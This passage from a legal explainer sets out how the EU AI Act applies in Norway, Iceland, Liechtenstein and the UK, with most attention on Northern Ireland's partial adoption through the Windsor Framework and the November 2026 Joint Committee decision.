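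The EU also allowed more time for the GDPR, whose duties did not apply until two years after it entered into force. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied after six months. By November 2026 they had applied in the EU for 21 months but were still not law in Norway. Such delays are common in the EEA, where several hundred EU laws have usually been awaiting incorporation at any given time in the past decade.

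Norway could still have a law ready before the heaviest duties, the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring, begin in December 2027. If the government presents a bill in spring 2027 and the Storting handles it as fast as it did the GDPR, the law could be ready by that summer or autumn. This is much more likely than it was a year ago because the EU has postponed those rules. But a Norwegian statute cannot by itself put the Act into the EEA Agreement, and the talks with the EU could easily take longer than passing the bill.

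### What applies in Norway today

If a Norwegian furniture company develops a customer service chatbot and offers it only to customers in Norway, the EU AI Act does not require the company to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Nkom cannot fine the company under the Act for leaving out the notice.

If the company opens the same chatbot to customers in Sweden, it has to inform them, because it then offers the system in the EU. Swedish authorities can enforce the duty there. The company may well show the notice to its Norwegian customers too, since one version is cheaper to maintain than two, but the Act does not require it to.

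Tung stressed in August that data protection law, the penal code and copyright law still apply to AI despite the delay. If the Norwegian chatbot stores customers' names and complaints, for example, the company must comply with the GDPR, which is Norwegian law.

Incorporating the AI Act into the EEA Agreement would change Norwegian companies' obligations both in the EU and in Norway. At present the EU treats Norway as a third country under the Act. If this is still so in December 2027, a Norwegian developer of hiring software will need an authorised representative in the EU before it can sell to an employer in Stockholm, as a Swiss developer will. Once the Act is incorporated, references to the Union's territory will generally include Norway, so the Norwegian developer will no longer need a representative. However, its other duties under the Act will also apply when it sells to an employer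 in Bergen.

### Iceland and Liechtenstein

Iceland and Liechtenstein are currently in the same position as Norway, because the Joint Committee makes one decision for all three countries and has not yet made it for the AI Act. Iceland, like Norway, has to pass national legislation to give an EU regulation effect, but in Liechtenstein an incorporated regulation applies directly once the committee's decision is in force. Liechtenstein still needs national rules on matters such as which authority will supervise compliance. Each country can make its own reservation under Article 103, so a parliamentary delay in one can hold up the Act in the other two.

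## The United Kingdom and the exception for Northern Ireland

The AI Act is not law in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). A few of its articles have applied in Northern Ireland since 2024, with almost no practical effect, and on 10 November 2026 the UK and the EU agreed to go further.

### Great Britain

Most EU law stopped applying in Great Britain when the post-Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Britain had kept the GDPR as domestic law, but it could not do the same with the AI Act because the Commission did not propose it until April 2021. The UK Parliament has not adopted the Act since.

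Britain has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, deals with AI systems that process personal data. The Belfast law firm Tughans writes in *Emerging AI laws and regulations* that its advice on AI mostly concerns data protection, intellectual property, confidentiality and discrimination at work.

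The government announced legislation in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, but only for developers of the most powerful AI models. Such a law would leave out most of what the AI Act covers, including hiring software. In November 2025 the government said it was still developing its approach to AI, and by early December 2026 Parliament had not passed an AI act.

On the day of the King's Speech, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) sent Parliament and the Northern Ireland Assembly a memorandum on the EU AI Act. The memorandum states that businesses outside the EU will have to comply if they sell an AI system in the EU or if its output is used there. A company in Leeds that sells a hiring tool to an employer in Munich will therefore have to comply, just as a company in Zurich would. The department found no direct financial implications for the UK itself.

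### Two routes into Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has a land border with Ireland, an EU member. To avoid checks at that border, the Windsor Framework keeps EU rules on goods in force in Northern Ireland, so that a product made there can be sold in Dublin as freely as one made in Cork. Annex 2 of the Framework lists these laws. British authorities enforce them, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what they mean.

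Article 13 of the Framework provides two routes for later EU laws to apply in Northern Ireland. Under one of them, Article 13(3), when the EU amends or replaces a law listed in Annex 2, the new version applies automatically, whereas for Norway the EEA Joint Committee must first adopt a decision.

The Northern Ireland Assembly can try to stop such a change with the "Stormont brake". The Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the procedure. Thirty of the Assembly's 90 members, from at least two parties, must ask the UK government to act. The new version must differ significantly from the old one and have a significant and lasting impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland. If the government agrees that these conditions are met, it notifies the EU within two months of the law's publication. The old version then stays in force.

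Article 13(4) covers EU laws that concern the Framework's subjects but neither amend nor replace a listed law. These apply only if the UK-EU Joint Committee adds them to Annex 2, so the UK can refuse. If it does, the committee must look for other ways to keep the Framework working. If the committee takes no decision within a reasonable time, the EU may take "appropriate remedial measures".

The Assembly also has a role in this route. Schedule 6B of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 normally forbids a UK minister to agree to a new law unless the Assembly has passed an "applicability motion" with cross-community support, meaning support from both unionists and nationalists. A minister can agree without a motion in exceptional circumstances, or if the new law would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

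The Assembly's consent is less of an obstacle than the general rule suggests, because ministers have used the second exception for other EU laws. In one case, recorded by the UK Parliament, the government explained its reasons in a written statement before agreeing to add one law. In another, the Northern Ireland Office told the Assembly's Speaker that the government would agree to add four.

### What came in automatically

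Articles 103 to 107 and Article 109 of the AI Act applied automatically in Northern Ireland because they amend EU laws listed in Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework. Those laws cover tractors, motorcycles, cars, marine equipment and railways. The amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI systems that serve as safety components in these products, such as automatic braking in a tractor.

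That is an instruction to the Commission and puts no duty on manufacturers in Northern Ireland. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected "limited (if any) impact in practice", because the high-risk requirements were in other parts of the Act and the Commission gained no new powers. The Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee examines such changes. On 25 July 2024, a week after the government notified it of the Act, the committee decided not to hold an inquiry, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

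The committee did hold an inquiry in August 2026 into Article 3 of the AI Omnibus, which amends the EU's Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies in Northern Ireland because it replaced a directive listed in Annex 2. Article 3 obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and the Cabinet Office (2026) expects these by 2 August 2028. They will cover only machinery that uses AI as a safety component and that already needs an outside assessment, or would need one if the manufacturer did not follow recognised standards. For example, they could affect a quarry crusher whose AI stops the machine when someone comes too close, but would not apply to AI that only tracks the crusher's performance.

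The committee concluded that the change did not differ significantly from the existing regulation and would not have a significant impact on everyday life. It had decided to count only negative impacts. Its evidence came mainly from the UK government and Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. A public survey, open for ten days in August, received no responses, and the only emailed reply came from the Information Commissioner's Office. The committee's conclusion is therefore weak evidence of what manufacturers think. Thirty Assembly members still asked for the brake before the 24 September deadline.

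The committee noted in its report that the rest of the AI Omnibus, including its amendments to the AI Act, did not apply in Northern Ireland. That was correct in August 2026, but by then the main part of the Act was the subject of a separate negotiation under Article 13(4).

### From proposal to decision

On 24 March 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU seek to add the AI Act to Annex 2. Irish Legal News reported that week, in *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act*, that the UK government would not say whether it agreed. On 3 April, Lord Frost, Britain's former chief Brexit negotiator, asked in the written question *Windsor Framework* (2025) whether the government planned to accept the EU's position.

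The EU's member states settled that position on 14 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), which attaches a draft of the Joint Committee's decision. The Council's decision did not make the Act apply in Northern Ireland, because the Council can decide only what the EU will ask for. The technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament on 30 April that the Act would apply only after an agreement in the Joint Committee, and even then "to a limited extent". Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the proposal in the same terms that November.

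The two sides reportedly concluded their talks in May 2026. On 4 November, the UK government reportedly announced that the Act would apply to AI built into goods sold in Northern Ireland. Six days later, the Joint Committee met in Brussels and adopted three decisions, one of them on artificial intelligence, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026).

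*Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (Cabinet Office, 2026) is almost certainly the decision on the AI Act, although its title mentions only "a newly adopted Union act". The EU's 2025 draft decision on the AI Act had the same title, and the only other decision that day to extend Annex 2 concerned forced labour.

The committee left out the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, although the EU wanted it added. It agreed only to "examine all possibilities" for keeping the Framework working. Article 13(4) uses very similar words for cases where the two sides cannot agree to add a law.

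### What the decision covers

The 2025 draft is the best guide to the decision's scope, although the negotiators had 19 months to change it. The draft adds the AI Act only "as regards conditions and technical specifications for the placing on the market of products". It also covers putting products into service, but only as far as this concerns their free movement. It entirely leaves out Articles 102 and 108, which amend aviation laws, and Article 110, which concerns collective lawsuits by consumers.

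The proposal is much narrower than some accounts suggest. MLex's *Would UK's AI approach be at risk*, for example, said the Commission's view was that the Act "should apply fully" in Northern Ireland. Under the draft, a rule on how a manufacturer must design and test a lift with an AI safety component would apply there. An employer's duty to tell job applicants that it uses AI probably would not, because it concerns how a system is used rather than whether a product may be sold.

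The draft does not list the articles that count as product rules, so somebody will have to sort them. Most of the prohibitions, for example, ban both selling and using certain AI systems, and only the ban on selling fits the draft's wording easily. The rules for general-purpose AI models are even harder to classify, because a model is not normally a physical product transported across the Irish border.

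The draft AI decision was to take effect the day after its adoption. The Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee's *Decision No 4/2026* (2026), on forced labour, has the same clause. If the adopted AI decision does too, it has been in force since 11 November 2026. That would not bring forward the Act's later duties. Northern Ireland should follow the EU's postponed timetable, under which the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

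Once the Act is in Annex 2, later EU amendments to its product rules will apply automatically in Northern Ireland under Article 13(3), unless the Assembly and the UK government use the Stormont brake. The UK cannot refuse each amendment in the way it could refuse to add the Act in the first place.

### A speaker in Belfast, a speaker in Glasgow

Suppose a company sells a smart speaker with a voice assistant through a shop in Belfast. The Act's product rules apply, assuming the decision follows the draft. An ordinary speaker is not a high-risk system, so the company needs no AI conformity assessment. It must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a speaker. It may also have to mark the assistant's synthetic speech so that software can detect it. A speaker that manipulated children into dangerous behaviour would break one of the prohibitions.

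The assistant's AI usually runs on the company's servers and not in the speaker, so the company could argue that it sells a product in Belfast and separately supplies an online service. This argument would probably fail, since the speaker is of little use without the assistant. The draft's recitals also refer to services "that may affect the free movement of products", though its operative article does not repeat those words.

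The AI Act does not apply to the same speaker when it is sold in Glasgow, so the company can leave out the marking there.

A connected speaker sold in Glasgow already has to meet the UK's security regime for connected products, while one sold in Belfast has to meet the EU's requirements. According to guidance on the *Radio Equipment (Amendment) (Northern Ireland) Regulations 2025*, devices covered by the EU's radio equipment rules and supplied in Northern Ireland are exempt from the UK regime.

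Suppose a Belfast firm subscribes to online hiring software and uses it to fill a job in Belfast. No goods are involved, so the Act probably does not apply, even after the November decision. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. If the firm uses the software to choose staff for its branch across the border in Dundalk, the Act applies to that use under Article 2, as it would for a Swiss firm.

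The Londonderry Chamber of Commerce advises businesses that trade or provide services across the border to check whether the Act covers them, which is sensible for firms near Dundalk or Derry. However, the chamber's reference to outputs "affecting people located" in the EU is broader than the wording of Article 2.

### Trade across one border or the other

The case for adding the product rules rests on the open border with Ireland, which lets goods from Northern Ireland enter the EU's single market without checks. If a manufacturer in Newry could sell machines in Northern Ireland that did not meet the AI Act, the EU would have to accept that some would reach Dublin, which would weaken the single market, or look for them somewhere, which would lead back to border checks.

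Manufacturers in Northern Ireland can also gain from having the same rules as the EU. In its letter to the scrutiny committee about machinery, the Cabinet Office argued that applying the EU's changes would help them keep access to both the British and the EU markets. If the changes did not apply, a company would still have to meet them to sell in the EU. It might also have trouble obtaining the CE mark from outside assessors, and machinery needs that mark to be sold in Northern Ireland too. The Cabinet Office expected little effect on trade with Great Britain, because most machinery suppliers already work to EU rules. This is plausible for machinery, but may not be true of a small British company that makes consumer gadgets and has never exported.

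The main objection is that the decision separates Northern Ireland further from the rest of the UK. When the Commission published its proposal, Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, accepted that it avoids a hard border. But he warned of a growing "regulatory gulf" within the UK that could put an AI company in Belfast at a disadvantage to one in Brighton (Irish Legal News, *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*).

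If the decision covers only products, a Belfast company that sells online software to British customers has no new duties. The rules depend on where a product is sold, not where its maker is based, so a speaker company in Brighton has to meet them for its sales in Belfast. A Belfast company is worse off mainly because the extra rules apply in its home market. In *NI businesses may be impacted by both EU and UK AI laws* (2025), the law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out that a company already selling in the EU would notice little change, but added that businesses in Northern Ireland may have to comply with two sets of AI rules if the UK passes its own.

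Shoppers in Northern Ireland could also lose access to some products sold in Great Britain, because a British company with few customers in Northern Ireland might stop selling there to avoid the cost of compliance. That cost is probably too low for a company to withdraw an ordinary speaker, but it will be higher for products with AI safety components once the high-risk rules begin in 2028.

Another objection is democratic, because people in Northern Ireland had no part in passing the Act. They elect no members of the European Parliament, and the UK has no vote in the Council. The Assembly's vote under Schedule 6B is meant to make up for some of this. Whether a minister can properly do without that vote for the AI Act depends on what counts as a new regulatory border. Great Britain has no equivalent rules for AI in products, which suggests that the Act does create one. The government's reply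 on machinery suggests that it does not. On its reasoning, a difference in the rules hardly matters if most companies follow the stricter ones anyway.

At their summit on 20 November 2026, ten days after the decision, the EU and the UK promised to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland and to protect the UK's internal market, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). For AI in goods, these aims will be easier to reconcile if Great Britain eventually adopts product rules similar to the EU's. The Cabinet Office wrote in August that it would consider AI requirements when it updates the rules for machinery sold in Great Britain, but it did not commit to matching the EU's requirements.
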